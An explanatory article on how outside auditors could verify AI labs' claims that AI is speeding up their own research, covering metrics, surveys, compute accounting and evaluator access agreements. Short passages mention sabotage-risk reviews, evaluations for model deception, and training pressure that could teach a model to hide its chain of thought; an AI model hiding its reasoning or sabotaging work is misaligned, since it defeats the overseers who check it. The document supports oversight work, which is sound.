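# External auditor access to AI companies' internal research productivity data

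## Why outsiders want to check AI companies' claims about research speed

Frontier labs, of which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. During 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both published figures on how much their models now help to build the next ones. If the models help a lot, a lab gets better models sooner and can use those to speed up its work further. The end point would be an AI system that designs and trains its own successor, which the industry calls recursive self-improvement (RSI). Anthropic says it has not reached that point, and OpenAI says it is making progress towards it. The companies keep the records that would show how fast this is happening, such as benchmark scores for unreleased models, logs of what AI agents did, and staff surveys, but outsiders mostly see what the companies choose to publish.

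### How AI enters the work

Research at a frontier lab consists of many smaller jobs that depend on each other. A researcher has an idea, such as a different way to filter training data. Someone writes the code to try it, runs it on small models, reads the results and decides whether to go on. If the idea still looks promising, engineers build it into the large and expensive training run that produces the next flagship model. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), a first attempt by the research organisation Epoch AI to list all these jobs, has over sixty tasks under six headings: deciding, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. OpenAI writes in *Research acceleration* (2026) that capabilities advance when all the steps go right together, and that a failure at any one of them can hold up the rest.

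*When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay by Anthropic, describes how AI entered the company's work through coding. In 2021 staff typed their own code, and from 2023 they copied snippets from chatbots. From 2025 they had agents, AI systems that use tools to carry out tasks over many steps, which could edit whole files. The agents of mid-2026 run code themselves and delegate hours of work to other agents. The essay also reports that Claude, Anthropic's model, wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026.

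Agents also run experiments, at least where someone has already fixed the goal. Anthropic gives each new model the code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make that code faster. Claude Opus 4 managed about a threefold speedup in May 2025 and Claude Mythos Preview about 52-fold in April 2026, where a skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach fourfold. (Anthropic warns against reading this as a speedup of real training.)

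The evidence is weakest for choosing what to try. Anthropic asked its models for a better next step at 129 moments when a researcher had gone off course, and an AI judge preferred the best model's suggestion 64% of the time. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the model's suggestion only about 20% of the time. OpenAI also finds that high-level planning makes up a minimal fraction of its agents' output.

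### Uplift and acceleration

*Uplift* and *acceleration* are easy to confuse. Uplift is how much more a person or team gets done with AI tools than they would without them. Acceleration is a rise in the rate at which a company's models improve, whatever the cause.

An engineer can truthfully report that AI made coding ten times as fast even when the whole project sped up far less. Suppose a team needs 100 working days to turn an idea into a tested improvement. It spends 20 of them writing code and 80 on everything else, such as choosing the idea, waiting for training runs, and interpreting the results. If AI makes the coding ten times as fast, the 20 days shrink to 2 and the project takes 82 days, so the team is 100/82, or about 1.22, times as fast as before. Even if coding took no time, the project would still take 80 days, a speedup of 1.25 times.

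If a share *p* of the work becomes *s* times as fast, the whole becomes 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times as fast. This is Amdahl's law, from computing. Anthropic says it applies to its own work, because its staff now produce so much code that human review has become a bottleneck.

Real teams change their mix of work, which the example does not allow for. In April 2026, Claude shipped over 800 fixes for a class of software errors at Anthropic, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same. But nobody would have spent four years on it, so the fixes were extra work, and it is hard to say how much they contributed to the next model.

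Uplift leads to acceleration only through further steps, and some of the gain can be lost at each one. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) models AI progress as a set of feedback loops and shows that the net effect depends on the product of the elasticities around each loop. An elasticity is the percentage by which one quantity changes when another rises by one per cent. Because the elasticities are multiplied, a single low one weakens the whole loop, as when extra experiments yield few extra ideas. By the paper's rough calculation, the loops are not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration by themselves, though they seem to be strengthening. Acceleration can also occur without any uplift if a company starts adding computing power faster than it used to.

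Measures of Anthropic's productivity gains differ widely. In the second quarter of 2026, its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent claimed about four times the output. By the autumn, staff with the most capable internal model estimated that they were around 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* The only one of these figures that estimates acceleration comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests frontier models, which by then estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before.

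### OpenAI's "automated research intern"

On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that, "according to our measurements", it had reached its goal of having an automated research intern by that month. It defines the intern as a system that does clearly specified research jobs under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had set the deadline in October 2025.

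OpenAI published several measures of activity alongside the claim. By mid-August, its research organisation was getting 3.1 agent-workdays of effort for every workday of human labour, and the median researcher was using more than $600 of AI output a day at list prices. Experiments per active experimenter had reached a record high. As eWeek points out, the 3.1 figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. OpenAI also concedes that its available computing power had grown a lot, which by itself would allow more experiments.

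To check the claim, an outsider would need to know which tasks counted, how often the system had to succeed at them, and how much help it could have. The definition specifies none of this. OpenAI does disclose that a person stepped in at least once in over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours, which are much shorter than "a few days". An AI classifier decided which tasks had succeeded, and OpenAI left out cases where the outcome was uncertain. OpenAI says that its measurements are preliminary and that the overall pace of progress probably lags behind them. The claim may well be true, but nobody outside the company can confirm or refute it from the published charts.

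### What depends on the answer

The first reason to check these claims is that at least one company has tied safety commitments to them. Anthropic's policy contains thresholds for how much AI has sped up its research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who reads the policy's "dramatic acceleration" threshold as already crossed. Anthropic also publishes more detailed metrics, such as contributor productivity, but *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) notes that the company has not proposed a level of these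 metrics that would trigger limits.

Governments need to know how fast AI research is moving because faster research leaves them less time to prepare. If officials expect a dangerous capability in two years at the old pace, and the pace has doubled, they have one year. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) notes that institutions already take years to understand and respond to a new technology, and that nothing guarantees they will speed up along with the research. Officials also have more immediate decisions to make, such as what companies must report and whether to require a minimum of human involvement in AI research. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the rate of acceleration determines how quickly the risks grow, and that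 outsiders and policymakers struggle to see it because most of the research happens within the labs.

Forecasters mostly extend trend lines, and Epoch AI complains that these lines track what is easy to measure, such as computing power or the length of task a model can complete, rather than how close AI has come to doing AI research. Released models are also a poor guide. thezvi argues that the public models alone could still support the view that progress jumped once and otherwise continued at its old rate, but that this view no longer holds when unreleased models are included.

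Money is another reason to check these claims. The news outlet KSL reported that Anthropic planned to sell shares to the public in November 2026, in what could be the largest such offering ever. Investors would presumably pay more for a company whose research advances build on each other than for one whose AI tools only save its engineers some typing.

### Why a company's own figure may be wrong

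Companies can overstate their productivity gains without meaning to. Counting code measures volume, and Anthropic calls its own eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the true gain. Staff who estimate their own uplift have to guess how their work would have gone without AI, and Anthropic acknowledges METR's finding that developers can overestimate that uplift. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR gave the autumn polls very little weight, partly because staff had put little effort into their answers.

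A company's figure for how much AI contributes to its research can also be too low. Anthropic's system for attributing code to Claude has gaps, and OpenAI's usage metrics miss some of the tools its researchers have adopted. A figure compiled for one model may also be out of date once the company is using a better model internally.

Companies also have incentives to report both high and low numbers. A high number helps a company attract investors, customers or recruits, and a company that has promised an AI research intern by September has a reason to say it met the deadline. A company may prefer a low number if crossing some threshold would commit it to new safeguards, or if it is urging others to slow down. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a commentary on METR's findings, describes a difference between the public and private versions of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report.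 The public version said that AI was speeding up research significantly but "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just under two, which the company thought more likely too high than too low, but acknowledged that the true value might plausibly exceed two. METR read both versions and judged that the public one understated the acceleration. This could have happened without anyone lying, because the public wording presented an uncertain estimate close to two as simply below two.

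Peter Wildeford, co-founder of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, described the general problem in Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* (2025), saying that the companies "both do the homework and grade the homework".

### Four routes to better evidence

Here, an *auditor* is any outside party, public or private, that checks a company's claims against evidence inside the company. Outsiders can learn some things without an auditor.

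The simplest option is for companies to publish more, as Anthropic did in its June essay and OpenAI did in its September post. OpenAI argues that the law should require companies to track their progress towards RSI in public. Chan and colleagues propose metrics that would make such publications more useful, including how researchers divide their time and how a company splits its research spending between people and computing. They suggest reporting the sensitive metrics to governments in confidence, with perhaps only industry-wide totals made public. But outsiders would still have to take almost everything on trust, because the company picks the measures, defines the terms, computes the results and decides when to stop publishing. The current trend is not towards more openness, either. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development*, a chapter of its 2026 AI Index, finds that developers including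 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose even the dataset sizes and training times of several of their largest systems.

An outsider can instead review the company's documents. METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR objected to the staff survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions, and found that the argument overlooked the chance of substantial acceleration well short of full automation. A reviewer with no special powers can therefore find real flaws in a company's reasoning, but can't check the underlying facts from the documents alone. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the report relied heavily on internal test suites, internal monitoring and the survey, but only summarised them. METR had seen some of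 that evidence through other work with Anthropic. A reviewer who hasn't must trust that the summaries are accurate and that the company left out no unfavourable documents.

Working inside the company removes part of that difficulty, because an auditor there can ask for the raw numbers behind a chart and question the people who produced them. METR spent about eleven weeks between August and October 2026 studying internal data and interviewing staff at Anthropic. In September, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI both backed the idea of *embedded evaluators*, auditors who work inside a company for a period with access close to an employee's. McCandlish describes these as separate from the METR project. The auditor still depends on the company to keep sound records and produce the relevant ones, and the public has to trust the auditor. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration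 at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative.

The last possibility is a study that the outsider controls. The auditor chooses the tasks, randomly assigns people to do them with or without AI, and measures the results. Chan and colleagues include such randomised comparisons among their metrics and warn that they take far more effort than a survey. In return, the auditor gets a measured difference instead of someone's guess about how the work would have gone without AI. However, the company still supplies the staff, models and computing power, and could supply unrepresentative ones. Even a clean result would measure only the uplift on the chosen tasks. To find out whether the lab's models are improving any faster, the auditor would again need the company's own records.

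## The internal records an auditor would need

A lab's models can improve because the lab trains them with more computing power or because it has learned to get more out of the same power. An auditor has to separate the two, since a lab can buy more chips without getting better at research. Researchers do this with effective compute, the amount of computation an older training method would have needed to produce an equally capable model.

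### Splitting progress into compute and efficiency

The basic accounting is a multiplication:

growth in effective compute = growth in physical compute × growth in algorithmic efficiency

Physical compute is the number of calculations the lab's chips performed in training. Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a training method yields per unit of compute. Suppose last year's method would have needed 24 times last year's compute to match the lab's new model. Effective compute has then grown 24-fold. If the lab used 4 times as much physical compute as last year, its methods have become 24/4 = 6 times as efficient.

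The 6 is calculated by division, so any mistake in the other numbers changes it. If the lab left some preparatory runs out of its records and reported only a threefold rise in compute, its methods would seem to have become 8 times as efficient. The lab can also measure efficiency directly, by training small models with the old and new methods and comparing how much compute each needs to reach the same score. But a new method may help large models less than small ones.

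To tell whether a sixfold gain in one year is an acceleration, the auditor also needs the figures for earlier years. If efficiency grew sixfold the year before as well, the pace has not changed. If it grew about 2.45-fold, the pace has doubled, because two years of growth at that rate would give a sixfold gain. The auditor can't tell from these figures whether AI was the cause, since the lab may have hired more people or run more experiments, so the auditor also needs records of how the research was done.

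| Record | What it measures | What it misses | How a company could flatter it | What would expose that |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores of unreleased models | What the newest models can do on set problems | Work that is hard to score automatically | Train on similar problems, or allow newer models more attempts | Logs of real work; a rerun with fixed settings |
| Training compute | Calculations used to train each model | Failed runs and preparatory work | Leave runs out, so that methods look more efficient | Chip inventories and cloud bills |
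| Experiment compute | Capacity to test ideas | How informative the tests were | Book experiments under other headings, so that AI gets the credit | Job records from the computing cluster |
| Algorithmic efficiency | Capability per unit of compute | Gains that appear only at large scale | Compare the new method with a badly tuned old one | Training compute; a rerun of the old code |
| Headcount | Human labour | Skill and hours worked | Leave out contractors | Payroll and supplier invoices |
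| Merged code | Volume of code accepted into the company's codebase | Whether anyone needed the code | Count padding and machine-generated files | Samples of the code itself |
| Staff surveys | How much staff think AI helps | How the work would have gone without AI | Poll enthusiasts, or ask about speed rather than value | Output records; a randomised experiment |
| Agent spending | How much AI work the company uses | Whether the work succeeded | Report list prices and include wasted runs | Internal costs; logs of autonomous work |
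| Logs of autonomous work | Tasks attempted, outcomes, human help | Whether the tasks mattered | Drop unclear cases, or have the company's own model grade the rest | Raw logs, regraded by people |

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR reviewed several of these records at Anthropic: performance data, training compute, staffing data and staff surveys.

Estimates of growth in effective compute depend on scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems. The auditor needs scores for unreleased models because a lab may use a model internally long before releasing it. The Indian Express reported that Anthropic finished training one such model in July 2026 and had still not released it in early November. Even with complete scores, the auditor must use judgement. Lorica notes that METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times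 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when other labs' models are included. An auditor should therefore ask for the score on every benchmark, with the number of attempts and the tools allowed, rather than only a combined index. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the skills most relevant to AI research are becoming more difficult to measure.

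### Eight times as much code

Merged code is easy to count, but the totals are hard to interpret. Anthropic's eightfold rise in code merged per day is an average over its contributors, measured against 2021 to 2024. In July 2026, METR researcher Thomas Kwa argued that the rise implies coding agents alone have more than doubled researchers' total output.

Kwa uses a standard economic formula, the Cobb-Douglas production function, to estimate how much research output rises when code output rises 8-fold. The formula treats research output as the product of code and everything else, with each raised to the power of its share of working time before AI. If code output rises *M*-fold, the rest stays constant, and coding used to take a share *β* of the time, then research output is multiplied by *M* to the power *β*. Kwa assumes that coding took half the time, so 8 times the code gives √8, or about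 2.83, times the research output.

This seems to clash with Amdahl's law, under which making one part of a job faster soon stops helping. The law assumes that every project needs a fixed amount of code. If so, and if coding took half the time, Kwa calculates that even the fastest AI tool could at most double total code output. Output rose eightfold, so the ratio of code to other work must have changed. Either the extra code partly replaces other work, as when a researcher runs ten quick tests instead of thinking hard about one, or much of it is worth less than the old code. Kwa's estimate depends on the first explanation being the main one.

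Kwa then varies how easily code can replace other work. If it replaces other work poorly, AI must have made coding about 23 times as fast per hour, staff now spend only 17% of their time on it, and uplift is 2.75. If it replaces other work well, coding is 4.8 times as fast, takes up 83% of their time, and uplift is 2.91. The two estimates are close partly by luck, because the effect of replaceability cancels out when code output rises about 7.4-fold, and the rise here is 8-fold. In another version, AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code, and uplift falls to between 2.33 and 2.66. He settles on about 2.5.

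The estimate is much more sensitive to the share of time researchers spent coding before AI. The simple formula gives exactly 2 if that share was one third and only 1.5 if it was one fifth. Kwa chose one half because it was roughly the median of what people he asked found reasonable, and he admits substantial uncertainty. An auditor could replace this guess with a figure from old calendars or time-use surveys, if the company has them.

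Kwa also assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. In an early-2025 experiment, METR randomly allowed or forbade AI on individual coding tasks. Ten developers who did both kinds of task wrote somewhere between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use AI. If AI code takes 1.83 times as many lines to do the same thing, Anthropic's eightfold rise shrinks to 4.4-fold and Kwa's estimate to about 2. He doubts that wordiness explains much more than that. In late 2025, when AI already wrote most of the code, output per person was 2.5 times the old level. It has more than tripled since then, although the newer models don't seem much wordier.

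Some of the code may also be barely useful. Kwa's colleagues at METR now build things they would never have written by hand, such as a tool that draws how a project's tasks depend on each other. The formula also assumes that researchers divide their time to advance the research most, but some may write more code because doing it with AI is fun.

Kwa presents the conclusion as his own and says that others at METR disagree. One of them, Nate Rush, finds a doubling plausible but thinks Kwa relies too heavily on a single metric. Rush reckons that if AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, real code output has risen only about 2.5-fold and the argument no longer holds. Kwa's simple formula would then give an uplift of about 1.6. Rush also questions which group the figure describes. Anthropic counts anyone who wrote code in the past twelve months, so the average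 can shift when people outside research start coding.

Rush's objection seems right if the published number is the only evidence. An auditor with access to the code could narrow the disagreement a lot. They could take samples from before and after, remove every line the programs don't need, and compare how much they removed. They could then ask experienced engineers which of the remaining changes the research used.

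### Who gets the credit when compute grows too

Doubling researchers' output would not double the pace of research, because testing ideas also takes compute. Kwa uses this to explain why Anthropic's own estimate was lower. In April 2026 the company wrote that AI was "well short of" doubling its overall pace of progress. Kwa borrows a rough model from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. With compute fixed, an uplift of 2.83 speeds up research only 1.77 times, and doubling the pace would take an uplift of about 3.5.

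The same model shows how AI could get too much credit. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of Anthropic's current acceleration to AI. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more compute for experiments. By his calculation, accounting for that extra compute brings AI's share below half. If AI doubles a research team's effective labour and the company doubles its experiment compute in response, progress doubles. Without the extra compute, it would have risen by a factor of only 1.46, so an auditor who saw the productivity data but not the compute records would overstate AI's direct contribution.

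Whether AI should also get credit for the extra compute, because it made the compute worth buying, is partly a matter of definition, and the auditor should say which definition they use. Under either one, they need a record of experiment compute separate from the compute for large training runs and for serving customers. They also need headcount, because if the research staff grows by half, the model predicts about 25% faster progress even if nobody uses AI.

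### What staff can report

Some effects of AI, such as help with choosing an experiment, leave little trace in code or bills, but surveys can cover them cheaply. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 129 academics and PhD students.

The survey distinguished speed from value. A researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week, even though the dashboard hardly matters to the project. The median respondent reported a threefold gain in speed. METR asked about value in three differently worded questions, one of which was how many copies of the respondent, working without AI, the team would need to replace them. The medians ranged from 1.4 to 2. So a company could roughly double its reported uplift by asking about speed instead of value, without anyone giving a false answer.

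The survey answers may overstate even the gain in value. In METR's early-2025 experiment, which used much weaker models, developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. METR's own staff, who know this result well, reported the lowest gains of any group in the new survey. METR also examined seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could find public work to check for two of them, and concluded that both had overstated their gains. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, so the sample may also be unrepresentative.

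Changes in self-reported gains over time may be more informative than their level, provided people exaggerate by a similar amount each time. Respondents put their value gain at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, but they gave both answers in 2026 and may have misremembered the earlier year. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic staff using the most capable internal model reported about twice the gain they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. An auditor would do better to ask the same people the same questions every few months.

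METR advises AI companies to ask about value, survey enough people, and also ask managers or productivity researchers about their colleagues' output. Anthropic's surveys for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 each had fewer than 20 respondents. An auditor should probably send out the survey and collect the answers directly, since staff may hesitate to tell their employer that its main product doesn't help them much.

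### Agent spending and work logs

Agent spending is an input and doesn't show how much useful work the agents did. If a team's bill doubles, the agents may have done twice as much useful work, or they may have worked longer on tasks they failed. Logs can help distinguish these cases because they record what an agent tried, whether a person stepped in, and how the task ended.

Auditors can also use logs to check benchmark results. Evaluators often measure an AI system's ability by its time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that it completes at a given success rate. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam compares benchmark horizons with data OpenAI and Google have released about their internal work, and finds that the horizons on real work are far shorter. At an 80% success rate, OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October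 than extrapolations of METR's benchmark trend would predict. Naam attributes the gap to benchmark designers favouring tasks a computer can mark as right or wrong, while real research is messier. He uses little data from Anthropic because the company has not released any in comparable detail.

Auditors have good reason to distrust estimates of acceleration that use only benchmarks, but logs have their own bias. Staff choose which tasks to give an agent, and they will probably assign harder ones as the agents improve. The success rate could then stay flat while the agents get much better. To correct for this, an auditor could run successive models on a fixed set of old tasks from the logs. The auditor should also have people regrade a random sample of outcomes, since an AI classifier may miss the same errors as the agents it grades.

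### OpenAI's perplexity series

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published the kind of data series an auditor would otherwise have to request. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), disclosed how well successive OpenAI models predict text and proposed that all developers report this measure. He acknowledged that the figures give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position.

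Language models handle text in small chunks called tokens. For each position in a text, a model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. To measure perplexity, a lab runs the model on text it did not train on and records the probability it gave to each token that actually followed. The log-perplexity is the average of the negative logarithms of these probabilities:

log-perplexity = −(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*ᵢ

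where *N* is the number of tokens and *p*ᵢ is the probability the model gave to the *i*-th one. Perplexity itself is *e* raised to this number. A perplexity of 2 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had to pick between two equally likely tokens. Lower is better.

The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that GPT-3.5 scored a log-perplexity of about 0.99 on OpenAI's main test set, and GPT-4 about 0.91. Pachocki writes that a model scoring about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. He expects more new abilities between 0.68 and 0.70, but doesn't know which.

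The perplexity curve fell steeply in 2026. OpenAI attributes this mainly to long-term investment in research and compute, and only partly to automation. That may be right, but nobody can check it from the curve alone. Perplexity reflects effective compute, so an outsider would need to know the physical compute behind each point to work out how much of the gain came from better methods. They would also need records of the research to judge AI's role.

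Perplexity also measures only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict a huge body of text, and later training can add a great deal of capability. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the series shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, although OpenAI's models became far more capable in between. In his post, quoted in Mint's *Explained*, Pachocki acknowledges that step-by-step reasoning greatly increases capability without lowering perplexity. He adds that nobody knows the lowest achievable perplexity, so progress will seem to slow near it even if each small gain matters more.

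Comparisons between models can mislead, too. Lambert notes in *Perplexity of a probability distribution* that changing a model's vocabulary size is enough to lower its perplexity. Suppose one model splits a text into 1,000 tokens and scores 1.0 on it. A second model that splits the text into 1,250 shorter tokens, and predicts the whole text equally well, scores 1,000/1,250 = 0.8. That 0.2 drop is as large as the entire improvement from GPT-3.5 to the models OpenAI calls transformative. GPT-4o splits text differently from GPT-4, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for this.

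Microsoft avoided the problem by testing its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's test set, with OpenAI's permission and the same method of splitting text. The model scored 0.819. For comparisons among other labs, Microsoft's AI chief Mustafa Suleyman suggested dividing by the number of bytes in the text, which doesn't depend on how the text is split. OpenAI's test set is code from its internal codebase, so outsiders can't rerun the test without OpenAI's help. An auditor could bring text that no lab has seen and run every model on it.

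Mowshowitz wants Anthropic and Google to publish their own series. He suspects that Anthropic can't easily do so before 14 December 2026, because securities law restricts what a company may say just after it first sells shares to the public.

### Proposals for regular reporting

METR's *Response to Request for Information* (March 2025), a comment on the planned AI Action Plan, recommended that the US government ask the leading US developers to report how far they had automated their research. One metric it suggested was the ratio of research spending on compute to research spending on labour. This ratio should rise if AI systems take over work from people, because money would move from salaries to the chips that run those systems.

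The ratio comes from financial records, which accountants already know how to check. But it would also rise if a company bought more chips for an ordinary training run, and fall if the company raised star researchers' pay. A regulator would need the compute spending split into training, experiments and AI agents before it could infer much from a change. The time-use figures that Chan and colleagues propose would help with disputes like the one over Kwa's estimate, which is partly about how much of their time researchers spend coding.

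METR also wanted the government to add questions about automated research to its existing surveys. The Census Bureau already asks tens of thousands of firms about their use of AI every two weeks, and the National Science Foundation surveys what companies spend on research. These surveys would show how automation spreads through the economy, but an average over thousands of firms would reveal little about the few frontier labs.

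Reporting would also require common definitions. Ajeya Cotra (2026) worries in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that people are discussing how to audit AI companies before the companies have made standardised claims that anyone could verify. She is writing about safety, but productivity figures have the same problem. Anthropic reports code per "active contributor" and OpenAI reports experiments per "active experimenter", so nobody can tell from those figures which company's research has sped up more.

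## Access agreements between AI companies and outside evaluators

An evaluator who wants to read a lab's internal records or question its researchers must first agree on terms with the lab. The contract sets what the evaluator may see, for how long, and what they may publish. Two equally skilled evaluators could reach different conclusions about the same lab if one can read its training code and the other can only query a finished model, so readers need to know the terms as well as the findings.

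### The clauses of one agreement

In November 2026 OpenAI agreed to admit four outside groups as embedded evaluators. One of them, Transluce, a nonprofit research lab that studies how AI models behave, published its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

Under the scope clause, Transluce will examine OpenAI's internal alignment evaluations, which test whether models behave as their developers intend, and judge how well they catch problems such as deception. Transluce would have no mandate to pursue figures on how much faster OpenAI's researchers now work, even if its staff came across them.

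Transluce has six weeks on site, starting in early December. That is long for model testing. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) notes that two outside evaluators had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. But six weeks is short for a study of research speed, because an auditor would want to repeat the same measurements over many months.

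During the six weeks, Transluce can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI has not released. It can read their raw chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers), selected evaluations, many transcripts of earlier runs, and the documents in which OpenAI argues that its models are safe. Transluce can ask for more, and OpenAI decides whether to provide it. Transluce will then publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused, and how this affected its conclusions.

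OpenAI also vets the people Transluce sends and can screen them for security risks and conflicts of interest. It supplies the devices, workspace and computing power, but does not pay Transluce. Transluce can appeal disputes about access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

Transluce has editorial control over its report, with two exceptions. First, OpenAI sees the report before release and can request redactions of intellectual property and "other non-public information". Nearly all research productivity data is non-public, so under the same wording a company could ask an acceleration auditor to remove almost every number. Second, Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This restriction would be even worse for an acceleration auditor, who needs the scores of unreleased models.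 The committee receives the complete findings, so at least some people outside OpenAI's management can read what is withheld from the public.

### From confidential pilots to published reviews

Evaluators had far weaker rights a few years earlier. When METR tested early versions of GPT-4 and Claude, it was still part of another nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center. It worked under confidentiality agreements and had no right to share its findings outside the labs. OpenAI did not let it fine-tune GPT-4 (train it further on chosen examples) or test the final version. METR later said that its work should not be considered an audit of either model.

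By 2025 METR was able to publish its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), which examined Anthropic's argument that two of its models posed very little risk of sabotage. Anthropic gave METR an unredacted draft of its report, a critique by one of its own teams, and the internal evidence behind an earlier ruling on how autonomous the model was. METR also sent Anthropic an "assurance checklist" of assumptions it needed to rely on and asked the company to confirm or reject each one. One assumption was that METR knew about every unusual ability relevant to the risk.

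METR then asked to interview employees who had not seen Anthropic's answers, so that it could catch misstatements. Anthropic openly asked for volunteers on its internal Slack and let METR contact them and other staff privately. METR completed only one interview before publishing, and noticed no substantial inconsistency.

METR's follow-up questions led Anthropic to revise parts of its report. Anthropic had first answered that training put a negligible amount of pressure on the model's chain of thought. Such pressure matters because it could teach a model to hide its reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated and found that the pressure may not have been negligible. The first answer may have been an honest mistake, and a reviewer with access only to the finished report would probably have missed it.

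Anthropic had the right to review METR's text before publication. Both sides informally understood that this was to prevent leaks and not to approve conclusions, and Anthropic changed nothing. It also invited METR to judge the redactions in its own report by four criteria:

- how much Anthropic had removed, and of what kind
- whether METR accepted the reasons Anthropic gave in public
- whether the redactions struck a reasonable balance between the company's interests and society's interest in transparency
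- whether any removed passage was material to METR's disagreements with the report.

In its review about sabotage, METR found the redactions justified. The only ones material to its assessment concerned the growth in effective compute behind one model and the differences between that model and its successor, both of which bear on how fast the models were improving. METR saw Anthropic's estimates of effective compute and some of the method behind them, but it couldn't verify them directly. An acceleration auditor would need the underlying records to verify such estimates.

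### A pilot at four companies

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (November 2025) still described third-party assessments as evaluations of frontier models. In its next project, METR assessed whole companies, an approach better suited to studying research speed.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought. Each also supplied non-public information about how it used and monitored AI, and about trends in the pace of progress. METR wrote a private report for each company, then wrote the public report after the companies approved which non-public facts it could disclose. The companies had no right to approve the public report as a whole. METR sent them a draft a week before publication as a courtesy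 and made only minor edits in response.

Until a company approved the release of its information, it could also drop out for any reason without METR telling the public. METR says its need for good relations with companies influenced this choice. The clause makes it easier for a nervous company to join, but readers can't tell whether a fifth company took part and then left. In a study of research speed, such a clause could bias the published results towards companies that liked their own results.

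METR states at the top of the report that, except where noted, the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions. METR decided what counted as important and acknowledges that this was subjective. The companies also removed several interesting details that supported the report's main claims, and METR did not mark where. In Anthropic's 2025 sabotage report, by contrast, readers could see where each redaction was.

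### The dispute over publication

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that embedded evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators published. Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had apparently progressed by 8 October.

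The companies feared that embedded staff would take proprietary information to rivals. One of Reuters' sources said the parties had discussed having lab employees observe the evaluators at work, and barring anyone embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time. Charnock and colleagues also warn that evaluators who review several companies could accidentally pass on know-how. But another of Reuters' sources noted that the information an evaluator needs to judge risk can be the same information a lab considers crucial intellectual property.

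Anthropic told Reuters that the account did not apply to all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had already worked with controlled their methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. Reuters based the story on unnamed sources, but neither company flatly contradicted it. Reuters also saw a contract that bars an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

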